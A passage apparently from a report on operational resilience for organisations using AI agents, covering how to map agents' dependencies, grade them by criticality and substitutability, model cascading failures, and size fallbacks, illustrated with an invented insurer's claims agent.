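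A trace can follow such a chain if each agent passes on the trace's identifier. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes this for an agent that plans a program and another that writes the code. The planning agent's message includes the identifier, and the coding agent's software reads it on receipt. Sending and receiving the message then appear as connected steps in one trace.

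Without the identifier, someone has to reconstruct the chain. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so following a request across them requires joining the logs. This is manageable when one team owns all five agents. If the second agent belongs to a supplier, the customer probably won't have its log, and the traced part of the map ends at that agent.

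Each handoff between agents should have its own link on the map, with its own permissions. Otherwise the map won't show what the agents can do together, which may be more than either agent's owner intended.

### Identity and permission records

A company's identity system lists its accounts, passwords, keys and access rights. These records show everything an agent could reach, including what it rarely uses. If the insurer's agent uses its right to refund a premium twice a year, a month of traces will probably miss it, but the permission records will include it. This makes permission records the best source for judging how far a process depends on an agent's authority.

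Andrew Obadiaru, the security chief at the testing firm Cobalt, recommends identifying the agents and then mapping them to their "effective permissions" (Columbus, 2026, *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*). The word "effective" is important because an agent often inherits the rights of the person who made it. In an example a healthcare interviewee gave Elsayed and Jones, someone with access to patients' records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who has no such access. The colleague can then get the records through the agent.

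An agent that uses a person's account is hard to find in these records because its actions look like that person's work. The problem seems to be common. In a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, more than two-thirds of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*. Aembit, which sells access controls for software, paid for the survey.

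Permission records also suggest dependencies that don't exist, because many agents have rights they never use and could lose without breaking anything. It makes sense to ask the agent's owner about each permission, and to draw an arrow only if the owner or a trace confirms that the agent uses it.

### Process mining

Process mining uses the event logs of business software to reconstruct how work actually flows. Each log entry has a case number, an activity, a time and usually the account that performed the activity. A program uses these entries to map the routes that cases took and count the cases that followed each route. At the insurer, this would show how many claims closed under the agent's account and how many went back to a handler afterwards.

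Agents' own traces must be converted before this method can use them. Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Behavior Mining* that tracing tools record individual runs for engineers but don't sort the steps into standard activities that a mining program can compare. The researchers, all at the software company SAP, designed a log format that does this. The format, which ordinary process mining software can read, has separate entries for a user's request, the start and end of an agent's task, a model call, the use of a tool and a transfer to another agent.

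They tested it on a simulated coffee shop run by four agents. Eighteen practitioners placed orders and caused trouble, which produced 371 cases. The resulting diagram showed that the order agent processed orders 348 times and passed work to the inventory agent 191 times and to the customer service agent 66 times. The inventory agent passed work to the barista agent 180 times. The share-of-volume field needs counts like these. However, an insurer's processes are much messier than a simulated coffee shop's, and all four agents in the test ran on the same model.

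*From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026) describes another weakness of conventional event logs, which is that they record work as separate cases, while real processes are networks of orders, invoices, machines and people. If one storm damages a customer's car and house, the agent might assess both claims together. A conventional log would have to file that step under one claim or count it twice. Newer "object-centric" logs can attach one event to several objects.

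Process mining misses work that leaves no entry in the business software, such as phone calls and private spreadsheets. Like the permission records, it will count an agent as a person if the agent uses a person's account.

### Asking suppliers

A customer's own records seldom show what a supplier's product depends on, so the customer has to ask about most indirect dependencies. Baer suggests asking each AI vendor which models it relies on, where those models run and what the vendor would fall back on. She advises asking while the relationship is stable, because the customer has less leverage once a cutoff has begun. The events of 2026 suggest also asking which computing centres the service depends on and how much notice the customer will get before the model changes.

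The customer uses the answers to draw arrows from the supplier's product to its models and hosts. If arrows from two products end at the same model or host, the products share a dependency.

Suppliers could report their dependencies in a standard format. A software bill of materials lists a program's components and what they depend on, and *AgentHub* (2025) describes emerging versions that also cover models, datasets and configurations. The paper's proposed registry would hold each agent's declared dependencies. With a common format, a customer could use a program to compare fifty suppliers instead of reading fifty questionnaires.

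A supplier's disclosure leaves out whatever the supplier doesn't know about its own suppliers or prefers not to say. It also describes the supplier's systems on one date, and the supplier can change its model the next day. If the supplier's software returns the name of the model that responded, the customer can sometimes check the disclosure against traces.

Few companies see this far down their supply chains. Panorays, which sells supplier monitoring, surveyed 200 chief information security officers at US-based firms, according to CPO Magazine's *2026 Study from Panorays* (2026). Panorays' *CISOs Report More Third Party Incidents* reports that only 15% had visibility across their suppliers, their suppliers' suppliers and the layers beyond. The survey covered cyber risk from suppliers in general. Visibility of suppliers' AI models could well be worse, since a model inside a product is harder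 to notice than a subcontractor.

### Registers of agents and what they leave out

The map's agent nodes come from a register of agents. Nearly all of Elsayed and Jones's interviewees thought an organisation needs one first, to show which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. They also wanted an "agent card" for each agent, a short standard description that includes its abilities, its level of autonomy, the tools and agents it interacts with, and evidence that it has only the access it needs. The tools and agents listed on each card give the map its first arrows, which traces can then confirm.

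Most organisations have no complete, up-to-date register. The figures below come from three surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, ran one for Token Security (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) and another for Strata. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) covers the Strata survey, and the Alliance's *Strata Survey Finds That Enterprises Are in Time to Trust Phase* describes its sample. Sapio Research ran the third for BlackFog, a security company, which published the results (BlackFog, 2026).

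| Survey | Sample | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | 82% had found unknown agents in the past year; 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Strata | 285 IT and security professionals, September and October 2025 | 21% kept a real-time register; 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system everywhere |
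| Sapio Research for BlackFog | 2,000 employees of UK and US companies with more than 500 staff, November 2025 | 49% used AI tools that their employer had not approved; 51% had connected AI tools to other work systems without IT's approval |

All three sponsors sell products for the problem they asked about, and two helped write the questions. BlackFog's figures cover all kinds of AI tools, many of which will be chatbots. The 51% matters more for a dependency map than the 49%, because a tool connected to other systems can become part of a process.

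The Cloud Security Alliance treats the first row as a contradiction between confidence and reality. At least half of the respondents must have both been confident and found unknown agents. But an organisation that searches well will find more agents and have better grounds for confidence afterwards. The survey doesn't distinguish these organisations from those that found an agent by accident.

Columbus reports that a Fortune 500 customer of the security company CrowdStrike had approved 300 agents, then switched on a tool that detects agents on its computers and found 18,000. They included coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, so many may have been copies of a few products on different laptops. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were unauthorised. An organisation can't interview 18,000 owners, but it could group the copies by product and start with agents that can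 write to a business system.

Even a well-kept register may cover only some of an organisation's agents. According to *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026), the median enterprise runs three orchestration platforms, the software that coordinates agents. A register that comes with one platform may leave out agents on the other two. In the Strata survey, 60% of organisations' registers were in a custom or standalone database and 42% were in an identity system, with some organisations using more than one location.

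One way to keep a register complete is to make agents hard to use without it. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a design in which an agent that needs help searches the register for another agent. The search returns only published agents, not drafts or retired ones, which gives teams a reason to register their work. A developer could presumably still bypass the register by writing another agent's address directly into the code.

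### Agents built outside IT

Staff in legal, finance or claims can now build an agent by describing what they want or by joining ready-made parts on a low-code platform. These agents are easy to miss because their creators see them as something like a spreadsheet. Levy and Berger point out that such an agent depends on models, data, permissions and outside services, all of which can change without its creator touching it.

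The Token Security survey suggests where to look for unknown agents. Respondents reported finding them most often in internal automation and scripting environments (51%) and on language model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%), followed by developers' own workflows (40%) and purchased online software with built-in automation (40%). Administrators of these platforms can often export a list of what people have built.

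Levy and Berger propose registering an agent when someone creates or shares it, with an owner, a task, a level of importance, its declared dependencies and examples of good results. Their dependency map also covers the agent's prompts, files, schedules and downstream consumers, meaning the people and systems that use its output. Including unshared agents makes sense, since a creator may use a private agent for important work. But the creator may not know all of the agent's dependencies.

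### People who use the output unannounced

Downstream consumers are often the hardest part to fill in, because other teams can start using an agent's results without telling its owner, as the insurer's finance and fraud teams did. The best place to start is where the agent stores its results. The database's access rights and query logs show which people and programs read them, and a list of scheduled reports shows where copies go. Someone then has to ask the readers what they do with the data.

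The database's records don't show copies that people pass on by email. To find those copies, the interviewer has to ask teams where their figures come from. Finance, fraud and planning are good departments to start with because they collect data from all the others.

### The insurer's claims agent

The invented insurer uses all these methods on its claims agent. This is part of the map:

| What relies | On what | Share of volume | How the insurer found it |
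|---|---|---|---|
| Claims settlement | Claims agent | 1,000 of 1,200 claims a day | Interview, event log |
| Claims agent | Language model | All of the agent's claims | Gateway log |
| Claims agent | Payment system | All of the agent's claims | Permission records, traces |
| Claims agent | Photo agent | 300 of the agent's 1,000 claims a day | Traces |
| Fraud screening | Claims agent's codes | All of the agent's claims | Database query log |
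| Finance forecast | Claims agent's damage estimates | One forecast a month | Interview |
| Claims staff | Invoice reader | Most motor claims | Interview |
| Invoice reader | The same language model | All invoices | Supplier disclosure |

Only an interview reveals that finance's forecast of future payouts depends on the AI agent. Once a month, an analyst in claims downloads the agent's damage estimates and emails the spreadsheet to a friend in finance, who uses it in the forecast. The system logs the download, but the log entry looks like those for the analyst's daily downloads. The claims manager doesn't know about the arrangement. The interviewer finds it by asking the finance manager what goes into the forecast. The agent's owner now knows to warn finance about any change to the agent.

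Only the traces show that the claims agent passes photos of damaged buildings to a second agent, the photo agent, which a surveyor in the property team built on a low-code platform. In interviews, claims handlers say just that the claims agent "looks at the photos". The photo agent runs under the surveyor's own account, so the permission records show only an employee with normal access. The developer who connected the two agents during a busy winter has since left. If the surveyor resigned and IT closed her account, 300 claims a day would stall, a quarter of the insurer's total.

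The last two rows affect the fallback. Claims staff use a purchased program to read garage invoices, and its supplier has disclosed that the program calls the same language model as the claims agent. If a government order or an outage made that model unavailable, staff would lose their invoice reader on the day they had to double their output. They would then process fewer than the 400 claims a day listed in the fallback field, a figure based on the reader working. The insurer would need a removal test to find out how many fewer.

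## Grading dependencies by importance and replaceability

A dependency map soon has more links than anyone can test or watch closely. The insurer's partial map has eight, and a large company with hundreds of agents could have thousands. Grading the links helps the company decide which ones should get a removal test, a spare supplier or a senior manager's attention. The two properties that matter most are criticality, which is how much harm follows if the dependency fails, and substitutability, which is how easily the work could continue with another model, another supplier or no AI.

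### Shelby's matrix

Shelby combines the two in a criticality-substitutability matrix, which he proposed for financial firms in July 2026. He rates criticality as high or low, depending on how much the AI component contributes to an important business service and how badly its failure would erode the service's impact tolerance. He divides substitutability into three classes:

- **Substitutable:** the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in an acceptable time.
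- **Degradable:** the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI method, such as manual work or fixed rules, and stay within its impact tolerance.
- **Irreducible:** the firm has no workable fallback, so if it loses the AI it loses the service.

The two ratings place each dependency in one of four tiers:

| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Get assurance from the provider, plan an exit, inform the board, and work to make the component replaceable |
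| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running with the AI impaired or absent, and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain and monitor it, and check that it hasn't crept into critical services |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

These tiers cover five of the six possible combinations. Shelby's table has no tier for a degradable dependency of low criticality, such as an agent that sorts repair requests for an office building. Tier 4 seems the natural place for it, since losing the agent would do little harm and staff could sort the requests by hand.

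Tier 2 includes both a service that could switch to a tested second model within an hour and one that would need hundreds of people to answer phones. A firm with many Tier 2 dependencies would probably want to rank them further by how long the switch takes.

### The assistant, the monitoring model and the shared provider

Shelby works through three stylised dependencies at a UK financial firm. In one, a language-model assistant answers customers' first queries. The assistant contributes a lot to customer service, so its criticality is high. The firm still has a contact centre with enough staff to take over, so the assistant is degradable and falls in Tier 2. The firm should decide how long it can run without the assistant and rehearse the return to human staff. If the firm shrank the contact centre, the dependency would move towards Tier 1.

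In another case, a firm replaces the fixed rules that screen its payments for suspicious transactions with a machine-learning model. If it has scrapped the rules and has no other way to screen payments, the model is irreducible and belongs in Tier 1. Shelby suggests that the firm might keep a maintained set of rules as a fallback, which would make the model degradable and move it to Tier 2. The model does the same job either way, so a review of its accuracy and fairness wouldn't show whether the firm has a fallback. Shelby therefore wants firms to grade the dependency as well as the model.

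In the last case, a single outside provider's model runs the customer assistant, several internal productivity tools and a program that analyses documents from new customers. Shelby argues that losing all of these at once could be critical even if no single one is. He recommends grading the provider as a dependency in its own right. His argument fits the other uses better than the assistant, which he rated as highly critical in his first case.

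The invented insurer has a smaller version of the same problem, because its claims agent and invoice reader share a language model. The invoice reader would look minor if graded separately, since staff could read invoices themselves, but if the model became unavailable, the insurer would lose both the reader and the agent.

### One agent, several grades

The insurer's claims agent is clearly critical, but how easily it can be replaced depends on what the insurer loses and for how long. Without the agent, the backlog reaches the tolerance of 2,400 claims after three days.

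| What the insurer loses | Duration | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model, in an outage | Half a day | Degradable |
| The agent's model, in a withdrawal like that of Fable 5 | 19 days | Irreducible, unless a second model is ready |
| Management's trust in the agent's payments | A week | Irreducible, even with a second model |

A second model would not help in the last row if the fault were in the agent's instructions or permissions, because the new model would have the same ones. A single grade for the agent would hide these differences, so the insurer could record a class for each kind of loss and set the tier by the worst plausible class.

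Saúl Varela, a consultant on operational resilience, proposes adding a rating for "behavioral reliability risk", the risk that people can't trust a system's output under some conditions. In *What Your BIA Misses When AI Is in the Critical Path* (Risk and Resilience Hub, 2026), he argues that the usual ratings of criticality and recovery priority assume that a system behaves predictably while it is running. (A BIA, or business impact analysis, is continuity planners' estimate of how each disruption would affect the business.) The new rating would distinguish an agent that copies invoice totals from one that judges whether a claimant is lying, even if the two are equally critical and equally replaceable. Varela gives no scale for it, so a firm would have to devise one.

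Shelby's matrix is also untested, since he illustrates it with invented cases and reports no trial at a firm. He acknowledges that the ratings are qualitative and suggests scoring the effort and time of a switch numerically, so that firms could calibrate the thresholds between tiers instead of asserting them. He also notes that firms may struggle to monitor a model they reach through an outside provider, which can change the version without notice. He developed the framework for the UK and Europe, so it is unclear how well it fits elsewhere. It is also unclear whether two assessors would put the same dependency in the same tier.

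### How failure spreads through the map

A component's criticality depends largely on what relies on it. The photo agent in the insurer's property team is more important than it looks, because the claims agent relies on it and the payment of claims relies on the claims agent. Heinbockel, Noel and Curbo (2016), at the US research organisation MITRE, describe a method for tracing such dependencies in military missions. Assessors rate how much each task would suffer if a component it relies on failed or ran poorly. Software then traces the effects up to the mission and combines the results into a criticality rating for each component.

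The result depends on how a node's links combine. The claims agent needs a language model, the policy database and the payment system, and it stops if any one of them fails. If the agent can use either of two models, a model failure stops it only when both are down. According to *Consistent and Compatible Modelling of Cyber Intrusions and Incident Response* (2025), a 2016 dependency standard from the Open Group, an industry standards body, labels the first case AND and the second OR.

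A map that doesn't label dependencies by importance and replaceability can make an agent look more or less fragile than it is. Arrows from an agent to two models might mean that the agent can work with either one, or that it needs both because it uses one to read documents and the other to write letters. Each component an agent needs also lowers its availability. An agent that needs five components, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, is available only about 99.5% of the time.

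*Efficient attack countermeasure selection accounting for recovery and action costs* (2019) includes a third kind of link, in which a node's availability is the average of its suppliers' availability. This is closer to how claims settlement relies on the agent and the staff, because some of the work continues if either is lost. But a plain average would count the two equally, even though the agent settles 83% of the claims. The share-of-volume field in the dependency map provides better weights.

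### Two models on one cloud

The difference between AND and OR matters most when alternatives share a dependency. Suppose an agent can use either of two models, each independently unavailable 0.5% of the time. Both run on the same cloud, which is unavailable 0.1% of the time and takes both down when it fails.

The two models fail together 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. The cloud they share fails 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year, which is about 40 times as much downtime.

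The same figures show which purchase would help:

| Arrangement | Unavailable | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One model on the cloud | 0.60% | 52.5 hours |
| Two models on the same cloud | 0.10% | 9 hours |
| Three models on the same cloud | 0.10% | 8.8 hours |
| Two models on two independent clouds | 0.004% | 19 minutes |

Adding a second model is well worth it because it removes more than 40 hours of downtime. A third model on the same cloud would remove only another 13 minutes, so after adding the second model, the company should spend on a second cloud instead.

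The percentages are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. If the cloud failed only a tenth as often, it would still cause four times as much downtime as the two models together. Incident records from Microsoft also suggest that infrastructure deserves attention. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in the company's cloud services for language models.

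The assumption that providers fail independently is less reliable. When one provider fails, its customers may all turn to another and overload it. If the second model were unavailable for 10% of the time that the first was down, both would be out for 0.05% of the time, or more than four hours a year, which is 20 times the figure for independent failures. Three providers had trouble at the same time on 3 September 2026, which is a reason not to assume independence, whatever the cause.

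### The switch can fail too

An agent with two models needs something to switch between them. This is often a gateway, and both routes then depend on it. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes five faults in gateways and the programs that use them. One, reported by users of the open-source gateway LiteLLM, was in a counter that limits how many requests can run at once. When a provider failed, the gateway didn't release the places that the failed requests had taken, so the counter stayed full and the gateway kept rejecting requests. A fault like this appears when the customer most needs the gateway to switch models.

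Pandey and Singh found another fault in their own tests when they ran 100 agents in parallel. The provider returned an error, and all the agents tried again after the same fixed interval. Each wave of retries hit the provider's request limit, and 25% of the requests failed permanently, even though the original problem was momentary. Making each agent wait a slightly different, random time would spread the retries out.

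The catalogue shows how gateways can fail but not how often. Pandey and Singh work for a vendor, Metriqual, and chose the five cases from their own tests and public bug reports. Even so, the cases show a drawback to Shelby's advice to put a common interface between a firm's applications and its models. The interface lets the firm replace a provider without rewriting the applications, but it also becomes a shared dependency. It needs its own node on the map and its own grade, and probably a way for critical agents to bypass it.

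### When many firms rely on one provider

A whole industry can also depend on the same provider. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call this common-mode risk, where one fault can hit organisations that seem independent of one another. They write about critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, where shared models and data could carry a failure between organisations with no physical connection.

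A fallback that looks sound to one firm can be weakened by common-mode risk, which arises when many firms rely on the same model. Suppose an insurer planned to hire temporary claims handlers if its AI agent failed. If its rivals used the same model and that model failed, they would all call the same staffing agencies at once. The insurer's dependency map wouldn't show this risk because it doesn't include the rivals.

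British figures suggest that such overlap has grown. In surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common model providers made up 18% of all the providers firms named in 2022, and 44% in 2024. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) cites these figures in a case study of concentration. The board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published the report with a set of indicators for criticality, concentration and substitutability.

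The board designed the indicators for authorities that watch a whole financial system. A single firm can measure some of them:

| Area | Indicator | Can one firm measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Register of critical AI services and their providers | Yes, for its own services |
| Criticality | Number of critical AI applications from third parties | Yes |
| Concentration | Number of critical AI services that rely on one provider or closely connected providers | Yes, as far as its map reaches |
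| Concentration | What the providers themselves depend on | Partly, from suppliers' answers |
| Concentration | Providers' market shares in the financial sector | No |
| Substitutability | Cost and time of switching between AI services | Yes, most reliably by trying it |
| Substitutability | Relative cost and performance of widely used AI services | Yes, from public rankings and its own tests |
| Substitutability | Number of competitive providers | Roughly, from public information |
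| Substitutability | Number of firms using systems in which one company supplies several layers, such as the model and the cloud | No, only whether it uses one itself |

The time needed to switch is probably the most useful of these to a firm, because the firm can compare it directly with its impact tolerance. Public rankings are less useful for judging whether a model can be replaced. They can show that another model performs equally well on general tests, but not whether it can read the insurer's invoices or work with its payment system.

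Authorities can't easily fill these gaps for firms. The board's survey of its members drew 28 responses, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Only a few respondents reported assessing the criticality of AI services, and they tended to rely on firms' own judgements. The board found little evidence that authorities were evaluating substitutability in depth. It explains that judging criticality requires a detailed understanding of how AI interacts with a firm's operations, which a survey may not provide.

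The board's definitions also differ from Shelby's in a way that can change grades. The board defines a critical service as one whose failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. It says a service may be less critical if the firm can readily replace it, whereas Shelby keeps replaceability separate. A firm that mixed the two approaches could count the same fact twice. It might mark an important agent as less critical because a second model was available, then mark it as substitutable for the same reason. The agent would then be placed in Tier 4 instead of Tier 2, and nobody would rehearse switching to the second model.

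Spreading work across more providers reduces concentration, but the board warns that too many can make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage. A firm can also use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, and run it on its own machines. The firm then no longer depends on a provider's service, but it has to supply the hardware and skills itself.

### Calculating knock-on effects

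On a small map, someone can trace the effects of a failure by hand. This becomes difficult when there are hundreds of nodes, or when nodes rely on one another in loops. The inoperability input-output model is an established method for such cases. Researchers have used it to study blackouts, hurricanes and cyberattacks, as Sellevåg (2021), in *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences*, recounts. The basic formula is:

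q = Aq + c

Here q is a list with one number for each node, from 0 if the node works as planned to 1 if it has stopped completely. This number is the node's inoperability. The list c holds the initial disturbance to each node. A is a table of dependencies. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of node j's inoperability that passes directly to node i. Solving for q gives:

q = (I − A)⁻¹c = c + Ac + A²c + A³c + …

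I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The first term in the sum is the initial disturbance, the second is its direct effect on other nodes, and the later terms are its effects through two or more links. The sum settles at a finite value as long as the effects shrink from step to step.

For the insurer, suppose that its language model becomes completely unavailable, so the model's entry in c is 1. The claims agent and the invoice reader can't work without it, so each has an entry of 1 in the model's column. If the agent stops, claims settlement loses 67% of its output, because staff can clear only 400 of 1,200 claims. Suppose also that without the invoice reader, the staff could clear only 300. That costs another 100 claims, or about 8% of the total. The inoperability of claims settlement is then:

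(0.67 × 1) + (0.08 × 1) = 0.75

The insurer would settle 300 claims a day and add 900 to the backlog, so it would exceed its tolerance in 2.7 days instead of three. Claims settlement has no direct link to the model, so all of this disruption would come through the agent and the reader.

The example also shows a weakness of the formula, which adds effects together. If only the invoice reader failed, the formula would predict a loss of 8%, or about 100 claims a day, but the insurer would lose none. The agent would still settle its 1,000 claims, and the staff, who could clear 300 by hand, would have only 200 to do. Alternatives cause the same problem. Losing one of two interchangeable models does no harm but losing both stops the agent, and the formula can't represent this without extra rules.

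Sellevåg lists further limits of the model. The table's entries stay fixed, although people reorganise their work during a long disruption. Because the model comes from an economic model of how industries buy from one another, it also treats a disruption as a fall in demand, whereas switching off an AI model is a loss of supply.

### Filling in the numbers

The method needs an entry for every pair of nodes, even if most are zero. Sellevåg's example covers 13 sectors of a fictitious country, from electricity to air transport, and so has 169 entries. He describes three ways to obtain them. Analysts can study the physical connections, which takes enormous effort for all but the simplest systems. They can use national accounts, which record trade between industries but not an insurer's use of AI agents. Or they can ask experts to choose from a list of descriptions with assigned values, such as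 0.05 for "significant degradation" and 0.5 for "complete stop".

A company would mostly have to combine expert judgement with the shares of volume on its map. *Inoperability Input-Output Modeling (IIM) of disruptions to supply chain networks* (Wei, Dong and Sun, 2010) adapts the model to supply chains and develops a way to estimate the table for them. A supply chain is closer to a company's situation than a national economy is.

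Sellevåg observes that operators know how an outage elsewhere would affect their own service but often can't tell how their own outage would affect others. The insurer should therefore ask the finance manager, not the agent's owner, how losing the agent's damage estimates would affect finance. Because the answers also depend on how long the outage lasts, Sellevåg recommends separate tables for different durations, from under two hours to more than seven days.

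The completed table gives two scores for each node. The average of its row, excluding its effect on itself, shows how vulnerable it is to failures elsewhere. The average of its column, with the same exclusion, shows how much damage it can pass on. In Sellevåg's example, air transport is the most vulnerable sector, while electricity, electronic communications and satellite services have the most influence. On the insurer's map, the language model would have a high influence score even though customers are unaware of it.

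### False precision

Numbers like these can make guesses look like measurements. For example, Sellevåg calculates a total impact of 0.959 for a 12-hour disruption of the financial sector and 0.953 for one of electricity. He finds this somewhat surprising, since electricity has more influence on other sectors, and attributes it to indirect effects. But most of each total is damage to the disrupted sector itself. The damage to other sectors is 0.051 for the electricity disruption and only 0.014 for the financial one, so ranking the two by their totals would get the knock-on effects backwards. All the figures also rest on an invented case and on experts' choices between phrases such as "some degradation" and "modest degradation".

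Simple scorecards can mislead as well. Suppose a company rates criticality and difficulty of replacement from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A vital agent that is easy to replace (5 × 1) and a trivial agent that is impossible to replace (1 × 5) both score 5. Shelby would put the vital agent in Tier 2 and rehearse its fallback, and put the trivial one in Tier 3 and watch for wider use. The company can't choose between those treatments from the combined score alone, so it is better to keep the two ratings separate.

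People often reply that grades only need to show where effort should go first. The US Navy and Coast Guard developed a Mission Dependency Index for this purpose. It rates how much a mission relies on each building or facility. ERDC, the US Army's engineering research centre, tested how the Army could use the index to focus on the facilities that matter most. A manager with money to repair ten buildings needs to know which ten to choose, and small errors in the scores will rarely change most of that list.

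Guariniello, Grande and colleagues (2019) offer some support for rough ratings in *Quantifying the Impact of Systems Interdependencies in Space Systems Architectures*. They studied 27 subsystems of a planned space station near the Moon, using a method partly derived from functional dependency network analysis, another established technique for tracing how failures spread. They rated each link low, medium or high on three properties: the effect of small disruptions, the effect of large ones, and the point at which a small disruption becomes a large one. Rating small and large disruptions separately would suit the insurer, whose staff could absorb a small loss of the agent's capacity but not a total one.

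The rough ratings revealed an indirect dependency. Fire safety had no major direct link to the station's avionics, but it was critical to them because of strong links through power distribution and the crew's displays. Guariniello and colleagues concluded that three levels were enough to understand how the system behaves. The researchers still had to choose a number for each level, such as 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 for the effect of small disruptions. They warn that choosing exact values requires understanding how sensitive the results are to those values.

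A company can check this sensitivity by changing its uncertain inputs and seeing whether the grade changes. Suppose the insurer doesn't know whether its staff could clear 300 or 500 claims a day without the agent. The backlog would reach the tolerance after 2.7 days at 300 claims a day and after 3.4 days at 500. Both are far shorter than a 19-day withdrawal, so the insurer can put the agent in Tier 1 without measuring more precisely.

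In a three-day outage, the insurer would breach its tolerance if staff could clear only 300 claims a day without the agent, but would stay within it if they could clear 500. Nobody has measured how many they can clear, so the insurer can't tell whether the agent is irreducible or degradable. Having staff clear claims without the agent for a few days would settle this, whereas using a finer scoring scale wouldn't.

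## Whether the work can continue without the agent

To find out whether claims settlement can continue without the agent, the insurer has to choose a fallback, work out how much of the work it must handle, and test it with the agent switched off.

### Four kinds of fallback

An organisation can hand the agent's work to another model, an older rules-based system or its staff, or it can offer a reduced service until the agent returns. Each option needs preparation beforehand and checks afterwards:

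| Fallback | What to keep ready | What to check after switching |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | Working access, instructions adapted to the model, and past cases with known answers | Results on those cases, output format, speed, refusals, and every control on the agent's actions |
| Older rules-based system | Running software, current rules, and someone who can edit them | Whether the rules fit today's products, and how many cases they pass to people |
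| Manual work | Enough trained people, their access rights, and a written procedure | Speed and error rate, especially after the first day |
| Reduced service | An agreed list of what to drop or simplify, and messages for customers | Whether urgent cases still get through, and how much postponed work is building up |

Another model is often the only fallback that can restore the full volume of work within hours. But Merritt Baer of Enkrypt AI told VentureBeat that "models are not interchangeable". A new model may format its output differently, respond more slowly, refuse different requests and make different false statements. Baer concludes that a firm has to check that the agent works and also revalidate its controls. Suppose the insurer's payment software holds back any claim that the agent marks "low confidence". If a new model wrote "uncertain" instead, the software would pay those claims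 without a review.

Baer calls replacing the access keys the easy part. The harder work is in code that names the old supplier, in assumptions built into that supplier's software kit, and in the agent's own workflows. Users also have to learn which of the new model's answers to doubt, as the Pentagon's staff did.

A rules-based system is predictable and needs no AI supplier, but it handles only simple cases. It also goes out of date. If the insurer changes its policy terms in January and nobody edits the rules, the system will settle claims on last year's terms.

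People with the right access can deal with almost any case, though slowly. Handlers who lost their payment rights when the agent took over could assess claims but not pay them.

A reduced service helps only if it removes work. The insurer could deal with burst pipes first and ask other customers to wait. This would protect the people in most need, but the other claims would still count towards its tolerance of 2,400. Paying small claims without an assessment would shorten the queue, though some payments would be wrong.

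### How long a fallback lasts

If work arrives faster than the fallback can clear it, the backlog grows until it reaches the impact tolerance:

time to breach = tolerable backlog ÷ (daily arrivals − daily fallback capacity)

For the insurer, this is 2,400 ÷ (1,200 − 400) = 3 days.

The formula also gives the fallback capacity a firm needs. Suppose the insurer would take five days to replace its model. The backlog can then grow by no more than 2,400 ÷ 5 = 480 claims a day, so the fallback must clear 1,200 − 480 = 720 claims a day. That is 320 more than the staff can clear on the current estimate. If the old rules could settle 320 simple claims a day that the staff would not otherwise reach, the insurer could close the gap without hiring anyone.

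Staff cuts shorten the time to breach, but by very different amounts:

| Daily capacity without the agent | Time to breach | After a 10% cut in capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.0 days | 2.9 days |
| 720 | 5.0 days | 4.3 days |
| 1,000 | 12.0 days | 8.0 days |
| 1,074 | 19 days | 10.3 days |
| 1,200 | No breach | 20 days |

At 400 claims a day, a 10% staff cut shortens the time the insurer can continue without the agent by only about three hours. Even with no staff, it would have two days. The loss is small because the fallback was already too weak to matter much, though a manager could take it as evidence that the cut is harmless. An insurer that could continue through a 19-day withdrawal, like that of Fable 5, would lose almost nine days of protection from the same cut. It makes sense to redo the calculation before reducing the team.

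The formula assumes an empty queue, steady arrivals and a fallback that works at full speed immediately. If 600 claims were already waiting, the insurer would have 2.25 days. If the staff spent the first day reorganising and cleared only their usual 200 claims, it would have 2.75 days. A storm that doubled arrivals to 2,400 a day would leave the insurer 1.2 days.

Recovery takes longer than the outage. If the agent returns after three days and settles 1,000 claims a day as before, while the staff keep clearing 400, the backlog shrinks by only 200 a day. The insurer would need 12 days to clear the backlog, and another outage early in that period would breach the tolerance almost at once.

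### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

All these results hold only if the capacity actually exists. Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". In his view, human oversight protects a service only if the firm has people to do the work, those people can still do it without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep the skill. A firm that discovers it fails any of these conditions should treat that as a serious finding and regrade the dependency as irreducible, which puts a critical service in his top tier.

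Shelby states this principle without testing it, but it is hard to dispute. An auditor can check two of his conditions quickly, by comparing the staff rota with the capacity in the register and asking for the date of the last exercise. Competence is harder to check, because people may feel sure they could still do a job they last did two years ago, and research on how quickly such skills fade is mixed.

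### The colonoscopy studies

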